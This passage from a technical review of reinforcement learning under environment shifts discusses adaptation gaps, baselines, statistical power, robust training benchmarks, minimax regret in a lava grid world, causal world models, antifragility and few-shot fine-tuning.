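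*NovelGym* includes a measure meant for shortcuts, the change in the time an agent takes to finish the task. With the chest present, the PPO agents finished about three steps sooner on average. The original task has 13 listed actions, but an agent that used the chest could finish in four: approach the chest, collect its contents, approach the crafting table and craft the pogo stick. If each action counts as one step, the chest could have saved about nine steps, so the agents missed most of the possible saving. The reported saving alone doesn't show this, because it is measured against the agent's earlier time and not against the shortest time now possible.

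Automatic detection can fail in the same way. When researchers don't know when a shift happened, Wibowo and colleagues propose looking for a point at which mean performance falls by at least a chosen threshold:

$$Z_{\text{pre}} - Z_{\text{post}} \ge \delta_{\text{detect}}$$

In the harmless-lava example, the left side is 0 if the agent ignores the shortcut and −0.27 if the agent takes it. The threshold is always positive, so the detector doesn't fire in either case. A rule that responded to changes in either direction would detect the shift if the agent took the shortcut, but not if the agent ignored it, because performance would stay the same. Detecting the shift then would require other evidence, such as an observation that contradicts the agent's predictions.

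*NovelGym* also tested hybrid agents with a similar rule built in. They follow a symbolic plan and start learning only if one of its actions fails. The chest made no action fail, so these agents did not try to adapt. Their entries in the published results are blank on the grounds that the chest is not a novelty for such an agent, so the results do not record the missed opportunity.

### Estimating the best attainable return

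The adaptation gap gives the right answer in all three lava cases, but computing it requires $G^*_{\text{new}}$, the best return attainable after the shift. Methods that generate training environments automatically have the same problem with regret. *TRACED* (2025), one such method, defines regret as the expected reward of the optimal policy minus that of the agent, which is the same quantity as the adaptation gap.

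The optimal policy is usually unknown, so these methods rely on substitutes. One is the agent's highest return so far on the task, so an agent that had never tried the lava would appear to have no gap. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the common substitutes and found that they correlate with success rate, not with regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) traces this to the low scores that the substitutes give to environments no agent could solve. In practice, the substitutes favour environments that the agent already solves often.

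A more direct reference is the return of a new agent trained in the changed environment, but training one takes more computation. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FARR, a method that trains a PPO policy for each environment setting it examines. With a fixed computing budget, estimating each setting more accurately means examining fewer settings. In lifelong learning, *L2Explorer* (2022) similarly compares an agent that learns many tasks with a "single-task expert", which has trained only on the task in question. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) uses the same reference to judge final performance and how much experience the agent needed. For Atari games, *HackAtari* (2024) suggests comparing agents trained on the original game with people or with agents trained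 directly on the altered version.

A weak reference makes the gap look too small, so researchers with several references should use the best one. But the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to search for new learning algorithms, retested its winning PPO and DQN variants and found lower scores on seven of nine tasks, by up to 0.071. Researchers should therefore score the chosen reference again on fresh test episodes.

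*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) uses "optimality gap" to mean how far an algorithm falls short of a fixed target, often the average human score, rather than the best possible score. An agent that has passed the target in an environment has no optimality gap there, even if a shortcut has made much higher scores possible.

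### Baselines and controls

An agent's performance may rise after a shift only because the agent was already improving. A no-shift control, in which the same agent continues for the same number of episodes in the old environment, can reveal this. In Wibowo and colleagues' grid, PPO had a success rate of only about 0.73 when the shift changed how its network ran. Its mean success rate then rose to 0.807, but PPO did even better in the runs without a shift, so the rise is not evidence that the change helped.

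A frozen baseline measures how well the old policy performs in the new environment without further learning. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a collection of evaluation measures, lists the "adaptability delta", which is few-shot performance minus zero-shot performance. This difference isolates the benefit of adapting. A delta of zero may mean that the agent learned nothing or that the frozen policy was already optimal. The adaptation gap distinguishes the two cases.

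Comparing the adapted agent with one trained from scratch on the same budget shows whether the earlier training helped. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) defines forward transfer as the improvement on a new task over an agent with no prior experience. A new agent usually does badly after only a few episodes, so it is easy to beat. Training it for much longer gives a reference for the best attainable return.

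The baselines also need the same information as the agent under test. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compared a recurrent network with a memory-free network in a small grid world. The recurrent network initially led by 25 percentage points, but its lead on new maps was only 3.3 points when a memory-free network of equal size also received the current time step. The recurrent network had mainly used its memory to count steps, which helps when the reward shrinks with time, as it does in MiniGrid. A recurrent agent that does better after a shift may therefore not be using what it has learned about the change.

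*NovelGym* separates the episodes in which an agent adapts from those that test the result. Without this separation, luck can be mistaken for learning. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five episodes, so its best adaptation episode is almost no evidence that it has learned. Testing the agent more than once after the change is also useful. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) benchmarks 20 models that can keep records of earlier tasks. It measures the advantage these records give by subtracting each model's score without them from its score with them. It found that the initial loss of this advantage after a change did not indicate how much of the loss would remain several tasks later.

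Testing an agent only after it has adapted leaves out the reward it lost while adapting. Suppose that, once the lava is harmless, an agent spends two episodes exploring and earns nothing, then takes the new route every time and earns 0.91 per episode. The frozen policy earns 0.64 per episode throughout. Over five episodes, the frozen policy has the higher total, 3.20 to 2.73. Over ten, the exploring agent is ahead, 7.28 to 6.40. The exploring agent's adaptation gap at the end is zero in both cases. Reporting the gap for every episode, along with the sum of the gaps, shows both the final performance and the reward lost before reaching it.

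Tuning can also hide how much experience an agent needs to adapt. Researchers often try many learning rates and other settings in the changed environment, then report the best result. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) allowed tuning on only a small share of the agent's experience. DQN and another standard algorithm, SAC, generally performed poorly under this restriction. In a few-shot study, any episode in the changed environment used to choose settings should count towards the budget of $k$.

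### How many episodes and runs are enough?

If an agent's true success rate is $p$, the standard error of the rate measured over $n$ independent test episodes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an agent's true success rate is 50%, an estimate from five episodes has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The measured success rates of two equally good agents would differ by at least 40 percentage points in about a third of comparisons.

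A confidence interval shows how uncertain a measured success rate is. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study of automatic robot training, uses the Wilson interval, which works better than a simple margin of error when samples are small. By the Wilson formula, an agent that succeeds in all five test episodes could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 57%, and five successes in ten episodes give a 95% interval from 24% to 76%. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, recommends at least 100 episodes per task to resolve differences of less than 10 points. That may be too few, since *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 70% success rates requires about 356 trials per policy.

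A few-shot budget limits only the episodes an agent can use to adapt. In simulation, researchers can stop the agent's learning after $k$ episodes and then run hundreds of tests. If the agent adapts through memory, they can save its memory at that point and start every test from the saved copy. On a physical robot, each test takes time, so wide confidence intervals are harder to avoid.

Testing one adapted agent more times doesn't show how it would perform if it adapted again. The $k$ episodes may have been lucky, so the agent should adapt several times from the same starting weights. The original training also depends on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of experience. Reveron-Fonseca measured these sources of variation separately, using 30 seeds for each of two networks and testing every trained network three more times. Detecting a true difference of 10 percentage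 points in final success required 11 pairs of runs, and a difference of 5 points required 43. Repeated testing reduced those numbers only slightly, because most of the variation came from real differences between training runs. These numbers come from one small task, where three or five runs would have been too few to detect either difference.

A small number of runs can also make the uncertainty look too small. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the interval from three runs was narrower than the interval from 20 because the first three runs happened to agree and later runs gave different results. When Agarwal and colleagues combined results across 26 Atari games, intervals computed by resampling the data were too narrow with three runs but reliable with about ten. Single tasks may require more runs. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement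 Learning* (2023), several kinds of interval based on ten runs missed the true mean, while 20 to 30 runs were enough.

Averages can mislead when each run either succeeds or fails outright, as may happen when only some runs find a shortcut. One algorithm found by *RLDISCOVER* either solved a task with a score of about −130 or failed with exactly −200. Its mean was −178.6 over three runs but −144.9 over ten, of which eight succeeded. The number of successful runs is more informative than the mean in this case. A yes-or-no result is less useful when it depends on a threshold in a noisy curve. Reveron-Fonseca counted a run as having "acquired" the task if it passed a set success rate twice in a row. When he tested the same saved networks again, the result changed for 8 of the 30 recurrent ones. Measures of recovery time that depend on reaching a target can have the same problem.

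Return is a poor way to detect whether an agent uses a shortcut, because the gain may be as small as the 0.042 that harmless lava adds under a 640-step limit. If the agent fails in one episode out of ten on either route, return varies so much that an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 910 test episodes per agent. Recording the route would reduce this to a handful of episodes.

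## How far does robust training protect a policy that no longer learns?

A frozen policy gets all its protection from training. Ordinary training offers little, because it maximises the return in one environment, where the best policy may rely on details that later change. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *AI Safety Gridworlds* with a "lava world", a small grid in which the agent must cross a bridge over a lava lake. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The researchers trained two agents for a million steps on a single layout, then tested them with the bridge one cell higher or lower.

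A2C averaged a return of −78.5 in the changed world, and Rainbow, an extension of DQN, averaged −72.5. The agents ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Nearly all of the loss was avoidable, because moving the bridge by one cell adds at most a couple of steps to the best route, and a policy that found the bridge would still have earned a positive return.

Leike and colleagues saw two possible remedies. A policy could watch for the lava and steer around it, or follow a fixed route as far from the lava as possible. They trained on only one layout because training on many would have made the test much easier. Robust training instead prepares the policy for a whole set of environments.

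### Training for the worst environment in a set

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of environments that the policy might meet, and let $J(\pi; M)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$. The classic robust objective is to maximise the lowest return over the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} J(\pi; M)$$

Suppose the set contains three bridge positions. A policy that memorised the middle position might earn 40 there and −75 in the other two, so its lowest return is −75. A policy that looks for the bridge might earn 38 in all three. The second policy is better by this objective, although it does slightly worse in the original layout.

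A robot's weight, friction and motor strength can all vary at once. Nobody can check every combination, so practical methods only approximate the objective. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark, implements the main robust methods under a common interface.

The simplest form of robust training is domain randomisation. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws physical parameters from ranges the researchers chose and holds them fixed until the episode ends. The learning algorithm updates the policy as usual. Over many episodes, this raises the average return across the ranges, not the lowest return, so the policy can still do badly in a rare combination of parameters if it does well in the common ones.

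Adversarial training exposes a policy to disturbances chosen to exploit its weak points. In RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), a second network pushes the robot with forces of limited size, and its reward is the negative of the policy's. The policy and the adversary take turns training, each against the current version of the other. ATLA works the same way, but its adversary alters what the policy observes. A weakness that the adversary never finds stays in the policy, so the protection depends on how good the adversary is.

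A third approach changes the value estimates. The usual equation averages the value of the next state over the transition probabilities $P$. The worst-case version uses the least favourable probabilities in an allowed set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

An agent stands at the foot of a narrow bridge, and future rewards are not discounted. In its data, stepping forward always leads to the next cell of the bridge, which is worth 0.80. A detour far from any lava is worth 0.75, so the ordinary estimate favours the bridge. If the allowed set lets up to 10% of the probability move from the best outcome to the worst, the robust estimate assumes that the agent slips into the lava, worth 0, one time in ten. This lowers the value of the bridge to 0.72, so the agent takes the detour. RFQI (robust fitted Q-iteration) applies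 this kind of update to a fixed dataset. Its allowed set contains all distributions within a chosen distance of the recorded one.

In all of these methods, someone has to choose the ranges, forces or distances in advance. Experiments are needed to measure how well the policy performs beyond them.

### The RobustRLlib results

Chen and colleagues compared 20 algorithms, 14 robust and 6 standard, on simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. Some learn online, by interacting with the simulator, and others offline, from recordings. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds, then stopped the learning and ran every resulting policy for 20 episodes in each of 220 conditions. The conditions changed one factor at a time, such as gravity, body shape, motor strength or friction. On their scale, a random policy usually scores about 0 and a strong reference policy about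 100.

The robust methods scored higher on average at all four levels of severity. Their lead fell from 10.3 points under the mildest shifts to 5.1 under the most severe, and both groups got worse as the shifts grew. In the walking tasks, gravity was 0.9 or 1.1 times normal at the mildest level and 0.6 or 1.4 times normal at the most severe. The domain-randomised walkers had trained on values from 0.9 to 1.1, so the mildest level was at the edge of their training range and the other three were outside it. Robust training evidently gives some protection beyond that range.

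Not all of the lead comes from robust training. Many robust methods modify an existing algorithm, and some of those base algorithms already outperformed the average standard algorithm. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared robust methods with their own base algorithms, where a matching one existed. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Family of robust methods | Gain over own base algorithm | Lead over the average of the six standard algorithms |
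|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
| Online, disturbed training environment | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |
| Offline, generative models of the environment | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |

The generative methods have the largest lead over the standard algorithms, but most of it disappears when they are compared with IQL, the algorithm all three modify. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets cover too few of the tested changes for offline methods to gain much. The online gains are clearer but also partly confounded, because the two ATLA variants trained for about 5 million steps, as in their original configuration, while ordinary PPO trained for 2 million.

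One of those variants, ATLA-SA, was the strongest online method. In most tasks it has a memory of up to 100 steps so that it can infer a persistent disturbance from recent experience. It is therefore not strictly a frozen policy, and some of its robustness may be fast adaptation.

The severity levels also measure only the distance from normal conditions, not whether the task became harder or easier. In a spacecraft-landing task, the most severe level includes both runs with the engine at 60% of normal power and runs with it at 140%. The stronger engine may well raise the best attainable return, but both are scored on the same scale. An average over the two can't distinguish a policy that crashes with the weak engine from one that fails to take advantage of the strong one.

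### Untargeted and combined shifts

The developers of a robust method usually name the kind of change it should withstand. Chen and colleagues tested whether this target predicts where a method does well, running 16 algorithms on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, under 44 conditions that varied the source of the disturbance. DR-SAC, which uses domain randomisation to target changes in the dynamics, led on those changes and on delayed actions. ATLA-SA, which targets disturbed observations, led on those and on disturbed actions. Among the offline methods, the best one varied with the source of the disturbance. The stated target is therefore an unreliable guide to where a method will do well, although these two online methods did lead on theirs.

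Real robots often face several changes at once. Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA and RORL, the strongest offline robust method, on Hopper with altered friction, mass and motor strength, sudden pushes, noisy motors and delayed actions combined. They also tested both algorithms on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, with its own mixture of changes. Both algorithms fell below half of their normal score, and the combination was worse than any of its parts. Of those parts, changed dynamics lowered scores the most in both tasks. Delay alone reduced the Hopper score by about two thirds, because a late correction lets the robot fall, while moving the goal reduced the pushing score by about a quarter.

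Some of this loss was probably unavoidable. In the pushing task, the mass of the arm's links ranged from 0.03 to 32 times normal and the damping of its joints from 0.02 to 1,800 times. The best attainable return under these conditions is unknown, and so is the adaptation gap. The result also comes from only two algorithms and two tasks.

### Humanoids, drawers and language-guided robots

Chen and colleagues then used more realistic robot simulations and measured safety separately from performance. They compared PPO, two robust versions of it, and two "robust safe" versions that are also trained to keep a safety measure, such as strain on the joints, within a set limit.

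On the Unitree G1 humanoid, the two policies with the best returns outside the training conditions stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes with delayed actions. SPiDR-PPO, one of the safe versions, had the best return and survival under those delays. Its training adds a penalty where simulations with different physics predict different next states.

The second task was opening a drawer with a robot arm. SPiDR-PPO and domain-randomised PPO both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes under conditions outside their training ranges. But SPiDR-PPO kept the strain on the joints within budget in 84% of episodes, while domain-randomised PPO never did. The success rate alone would have made the two look equally ready for a real robot.

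The last test used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers fine-tuned it to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two arms, then tested it under eight kinds of change. The model kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur. The amount of change in the image was a poor predictor of the drop in performance. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much as blur did but reduced performance by almost nothing.

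Performance here meant how closely the joints followed a recorded demonstration. This measure is reasonable for detecting disruption, but an easier way of inserting the battery would count as an error.

### Robust to which change?

Older benchmarks show the same unevenness. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark that tests frozen policies under visual changes, and calculated how much of its training performance each method lost. The percentages are approximate because the team read the training scores off published graphs. The table gives the losses for a simulated robot hand under the easy and then the hard version of each change.

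| Method | Different colours | Moving background and lights | Different camera view |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 24% → 30% | 23% → 35% | 17% → 81% |
| SGQN | 30% → 64% | 26% → 64% | 18% → 43% |
| VRL3 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99% | 32% → 76% |

PIE-G appears robust to small camera movements but not to large ones. VRL3 performs almost as well on hard colours as on easy ones, but only because its performance on easy colours is already near its minimum.

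Two changes to the same part of the environment can have opposite results. In a driving simulator, a method called SVEA scored about 8% above its training level under mild weather changes but lost 96% on unfamiliar road layouts. Wibowo and colleagues classify both as changes to the initial state, so it would be too broad to describe SVEA as robust to initial-state shifts.

Percentage losses can also mislead, because they favor methods that start with low scores. In the hardest weather, DrQ's score fell 40%, from 38 to 23, and SRM's fell 51%, from 92 to 45. SRM still drove about twice as well as DrQ despite its larger percentage loss.

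Wibowo and colleagues also reanalysed results from Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark, for an ordinary PPO policy that controls a running robot. Its normal return was 5,751. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the observations cut this to 901, while adding it to the actions cut it only to 3,790. The same standard deviation may not be an equally strong disturbance in both places, so this doesn't prove that policies are generally more sensitive to noise in observations. A separate policy trained with noisy rewards had a return of 6,812 in a test without noise, 18% more than the original. Because this compares two separately trained policies, it doesn't measure how well one policy withstands a change.

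### What the lowest return leaves out

These tests all measure how much performance a policy keeps under a disturbance. The worst-case objective has the same focus, which has implications for beneficial shifts.

Suppose that the training set contains the door-and-key grid with lethal lava, $M_0$, and researchers add a copy in which the lava is harmless, $M_+$. The two look identical. Any policy therefore behaves the same way in both until it enters the lava. At that point it earns 0 in the lethal version, while in the harmless version it may still reach the goal. Every policy does at least as well in the new environment as in the old one, so the new environment never lowers the minimum:

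$$J(\pi; M_+) \ge J(\pi; M_0) \ \text{ for every } \pi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \min_{M \in \mathcal{M} \cup \{M_+\}} J(\pi; M) = \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} J(\pi; M)$$

Adding the opportunity to the set does not change any policy's score, so it should not change the result of training on this objective.

Making harmless lava look different from harmful lava doesn't help much if training maximizes only the worst-case return. Suppose harmless lava were grey and harmful lava were red. A policy that crossed grey lava and avoided red lava would earn 0.91 in the grey grid and 0.64 in the red one, while a policy that always took the safe route would earn 0.64 in both. Both policies have a worst-case return of 0.64, so the objective ranks them equally. The designer could break the tie by adding a separate preference for higher average returns.

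Domain randomisation does better here because it maximises an average. If half of the training episodes had grey lava, a policy that crossed it would average 0.775, against 0.64 for one that never crossed. But this works only if the researchers included harmless lava in the training range. If the two kinds of lava look the same, a policy without memory has to treat them the same, so it should cross only if the lava is harmless in more than about 70% of episodes (0.64/0.91 ≈ 0.70).

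### Is the lava worth testing?

An agent with memory can try the lava once and use the result in later episodes. Suppose the agent has $k$ episodes in a grid where the lava is either always harmless or always lethal, and it can't tell which by looking. If the lava is lethal, the agent loses one episode's return of 0.64 by testing it. If the lava is harmless, the agent gets a return of 0.91 in every episode from the test onwards.

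One way to compare plans is by their lowest total return. Another is by their regret, which here is the sum of the adaptation gaps over the $k$ episodes. A minimax-regret policy keeps the largest regret over the set as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \left[\, G^*_k(M) - G^{\pi}_k(M) \,\right]$$

where $G^*_k(M)$ is the best attainable total over the $k$ episodes and $G^{\pi}_k(M)$ is the agent's own.

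| Plan | Total if the lava is lethal | Total if it is harmless | Lowest total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never test | $0.64k$ | $0.64k$ | $0.64k$ | $0.27k$ |
| Test in the first episode | $0.64(k-1)$ | $0.91k$ | $0.64(k-1)$ | $0.64$ |

The lowest total for never testing is 0.64 higher than the lowest total for testing, regardless of the number of episodes. An agent that compares strategies by their lowest totals would therefore take the long way round in every one of a thousand episodes, giving up a possible gain of 270 to avoid a possible loss of 0.64.

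Under minimax regret, the agent should test once $0.27k$ exceeds 0.64. Never testing risks a regret of 0.54 over two episodes, which is below that threshold, and 0.81 over three, which is above it. With three episodes, the agent should test immediately, because each episode of delay adds 0.27 to the regret if the lava is harmless and does not reduce it if the lava is lethal.

The threshold of three episodes applies to an agent that either always tests or never tests. An agent that tests with probability $q$ and has $k$ episodes has an expected regret of $0.64q$ if the lava is lethal and $0.27k(1-q)$ if it is harmless. For three episodes, the two are equal at $q \approx 0.56$, which lowers the largest expected regret to about 0.36. Even with a single episode, an agent minimises its largest expected regret by testing with a probability of about 0.30.

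Minimizing regret can still make an agent cautious when, unlike in the previous case, it can't recover from a mistake. If lethal lava destroyed the robot for good, a failed test would lose the reward from all $k$ episodes, or $0.64k$. That is more than $0.27k$ for any number of episodes, so a policy restricted to testing or not testing would avoid the lava.

Neither rule uses the probability that the lava is harmless. If that probability is $p$, testing raises the expected total when $0.27kp$ is greater than $0.64(1-p)$. With ten episodes, the agent should test if $p$ is above about 19%. A designer with a decent estimate of $p$ should probably use that estimate, since minimax regret gives the same answer whether harmless lava is common or very rare. The worst-case rule is harder to defend, because it rejects the test even when $p$ is 99%.

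### What low regret requires an agent to know

In this example, a policy that always takes the safe route has the highest possible worst-case return, and an agent can follow it without knowing what lava does. Keeping regret low is harder, because the agent has to cross the lava when it is harmless and avoid it when it is lethal. More generally, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

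A causal model here is a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. It gives the effects of intervening on a variable as well as the correlations between variables. The theorem covers "local" interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant or moving an object two cells to the right. It also covers random mixtures of these interventions.

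In the proof, an observer learns about the environment by gradually changing the mixture of interventions and noting where the agent's best decision switches. Suppose that the lava is naturally harmless in half of all episodes, and that the agent knows this but the observer doesn't. The agent chooses a route at the start, without seeing whether the lava is harmless. The observer forces the lava to be harmless in a share $r$ of episodes and leaves it alone in the rest. Crossing then succeeds with probability $r + (1-r)/2$, and it becomes the better choice once this passes 0.64/0.91, or 0.703. An optimal agent therefore switches routes at $r \approx 0.41$. The observer can calculate the natural frequency of one half from that switching point and the known rewards.

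Richens and Everitt showed that, for almost all decision tasks that meet their assumptions, an observer with enough of these switching points can recover the whole causal network behind the reward, including variables that the agent never observes directly. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ instead of zero, the observer recovers an approximate model, which may miss some weak causal links. Its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under these shifts.

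The theorem assumes that the agent is told what the shift is. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but has to work out its consequences without experimenting. Being told about the shift makes the task easier, so an agent that isn't told must also know everything required here.

The reverse doesn't hold. An agent with a perfect causal model of the grid would know how to use harmless lava, but it would still have to find out that the lava in its current environment is harmless. The theorem doesn't cover how many episodes that takes.

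Two more conditions limit what the result implies for reinforcement learning. First, the agent's decision must not affect the reward by changing the state of the environment, which rules out ordinary multi-step tasks such as fetching a key to open a door. Richens and Everitt expect the theorems to extend to such tasks, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. Second, the agent must have low regret under interventions on all of the environment's variables. None of the policies in RobustRLlib comes close to meeting this condition, so their partial robustness is no evidence that they have learned a causal model. An agent that copes with fewer shifts may have learned only part of a causal model.

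### Does "antifragile" mean able to use opportunities?

Some researchers want systems that can benefit from change, which robustness alone does not provide. They call a system "antifragile", a term from the writer Nassim Taleb, if it improves under stress, but the experiments mostly measure something narrower.

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, studied a simulated drone that must avoid moving obstacles while an attacker falsifies its observations. They trained several policies in advance, each against an adversary with a different share of control over the drone's actions. During use, a selection rule switches among these policies and increasingly selects the one whose value estimates change least under attack. The rule gives older evidence less weight so that it can switch again when the attack changes. The drone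 flew shorter paths with fewer conflicts than it did under conventional robust policies.

By their definition, a system is antifragile if its expected reward improves over time in response to stronger or unfamiliar attacks. Improvement is measured from the start of the attack, so a drone could qualify by regaining only part of the reward it lost.

The proof that the method meets this definition also has a gap. It starts from a lower bound on the reward that rises as the selection rule finds better policies, but the reward itself can stay the same or fall while the bound rises. And once the rule has settled on the best of a finite number of policies, improvement under a constant attack must stop.

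The selection rule would be a poor way to find opportunities in any case, because it measures how far the attack shifts the value estimates, regardless of whether they rise or fall. A policy whose prospects had improved would therefore look less suitable than one whose prospects had stayed the same.

ul Abdeen and Jin (2025), in *Fragile, Robust, and Antifragile*, applied the term to individual network weights. They removed weights of different sizes from trained PPO policies for simulated walking and running robots, and they also attacked the robots' observations. They call a weight antifragile if the return goes up when they remove it. In an unchanged environment, such a result means that the policy was not optimal to begin with, so removing the weight closes part of the old gap. Under attack, they compare the policy with and without the weight, so a positive result may mean only that the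 smaller network suffers less. The attacks themselves did plenty of harm. The return of the one-legged robot fell almost to zero under moderate attacks, and that of the running robot fell from about 2,500 to 1,500 under the strongest.

In traffic control, *Antifragile perimeter control* (2024) tests how an agent performs as disruptions intensify. It attributes the agent's advantage over a baseline to rejecting misinformation. This is valuable in a traffic system, but the benefit comes from resisting a disruption.

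*Position* (2025), an argument for antifragility in AI safety, is more ambitious. It criticises training that only minimises the worst-case loss over a fixed set of disturbances, and proposes that systems use each new stress to prepare for later ones. This would help an agent if lava became lethal, since one death could protect it in later episodes. But if lava became harmless, an agent that kept to the safe route would experience no stress to learn from.

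## What happens when a trained policy is fine-tuned on a few episodes?

Fine-tuning continues a policy's training in the changed environment, starting from its old weights. In *Never Stop Learning* (2020), Julian and colleagues adapted a real robot's grasping policy to new lighting, backgrounds, objects and gripper shapes with less than 0.2% of the data needed to learn grasping from scratch, which was still hundreds of grasp attempts. With only five or ten episodes, the same procedure can easily make a policy worse.

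### One cycle of fine-tuning

In the door-and-key grid, after the switch from the yellow key to the blue one, fine-tuning begins by running the old policy for $k$ episodes. The policy keeps carrying the yellow key to the lock, and the learning algorithm records the observations, actions and rewards.

The algorithm then corrects its value estimates. Many algorithms keep these in a second network, the critic. Much as in DQN, each estimate moves towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and the difference is the temporal-difference error:

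$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A positive error means that the step turned out better than the critic predicted. Next, the algorithm updates the policy, usually by some version of the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; A(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad A(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make action $a_t$ more likely. The advantage $A$ is how much better that action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. In practice, an average over the $k$ episodes replaces the expectation, and an estimate replaces the advantage.

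The updated policy then collects the next batch of episodes, so a bad update both harms the policy and changes the data used for the next update.

### Few samples, old values and untried actions

A few episodes may contain no successes. If the policy still reaches the goal one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that five episodes will all fail. When all five fail, an algorithm that compares each return with the batch average finds no difference and learns nothing. An algorithm that compares each return with an old value estimate of 0.6 makes every action in those episodes less likely, including the sensible ones.

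The old value estimates can also be slow to change. Say the critic gives a value of 0.8 to standing at the door with the yellow key. After the change, turning the key does nothing, so the next state is the same as the current one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error is 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008. The estimate hardly moves because the algorithm computes its target from that same estimate. A large error of −0.8 appears only when the episode ends without a reward, and that correction then has to spread back to earlier steps.

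A pretrained critic can make fine-tuning worse even if the environment stays the same. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, fine-tuned the same pretrained policies on six simulated manipulation tasks, using either a critic trained on recorded data or one that started with random weights. The pretrained critic helped little or not at all, and on several tasks it made learning worse. It estimated values for the old policy, but fine-tuning needs the values of the better policy it is meant to produce. Three methods of adjusting the critic towards those values without new data made no difference.

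The third weakness is missing data on actions that the old policy almost never takes. If a policy uses a softmax to turn action scores into probabilities, the expected gradient for an action's score is $\pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$. Suppose lava has become harmless, and the old policy steps into it once in 1,000 episodes. Crossing has an advantage of about 0.27, but the expected gradient is only 0.00027, and five episodes will contain no crossing 99.5% of the time. The old critic still gives the lava a value of zero, so an algorithm that relies on the critic for untried actions would steer the policy even further away.

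Dong and colleagues found that a single pretrained policy produces a narrow range of actions, so a critic trained on them learns how good each situation is but little about which action to prefer. Training the critic on runs from several policies improved fine-tuning by an average of 26% compared with the ordinary pretrained critic. This variety probably wouldn't reveal that lava is harmless, though, since all the policies imitate similar demonstrations.

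### Why performance often falls before it rises

When a policy still works fairly well, a bad update can lower its return more than it can raise it. Suppose two actions have true values of 0.64 and 0.60, and the policy is more likely to choose the better one. If the critic overestimates the worse action's value at 0.70, updates will move the policy towards that action and the return will fall. New episodes then bring the estimate down, and the policy moves back towards the better action.

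Underestimates don't correct themselves in this way, because the agent avoids the action and so collects no evidence that the estimate is too low. Overestimates therefore tend to cause a temporary fall in performance, while underestimates can keep the agent from finding a better route indefinitely.

One remedy is to correct the critic before changing the policy. *HuMBLE* (2026), a study of locomotion learned from human motion, takes its critic from an earlier teacher policy, so the critic's value estimates don't match the policy being fine-tuned. It therefore trains only the critic for 5,000 iterations before training both networks together. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead guides the policy with a weighted combination of two critics, one trained on recorded data and one on fresh data, and changes the weighting on a schedule.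 Both remedies need data, and an agent limited to five episodes could use them all on its critic before changing its policy.

The abrupt change of training objective may also be to blame. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, replace the sudden switch with a gradual one:

$$J_\alpha(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{old}}(\theta) + \alpha\,J_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

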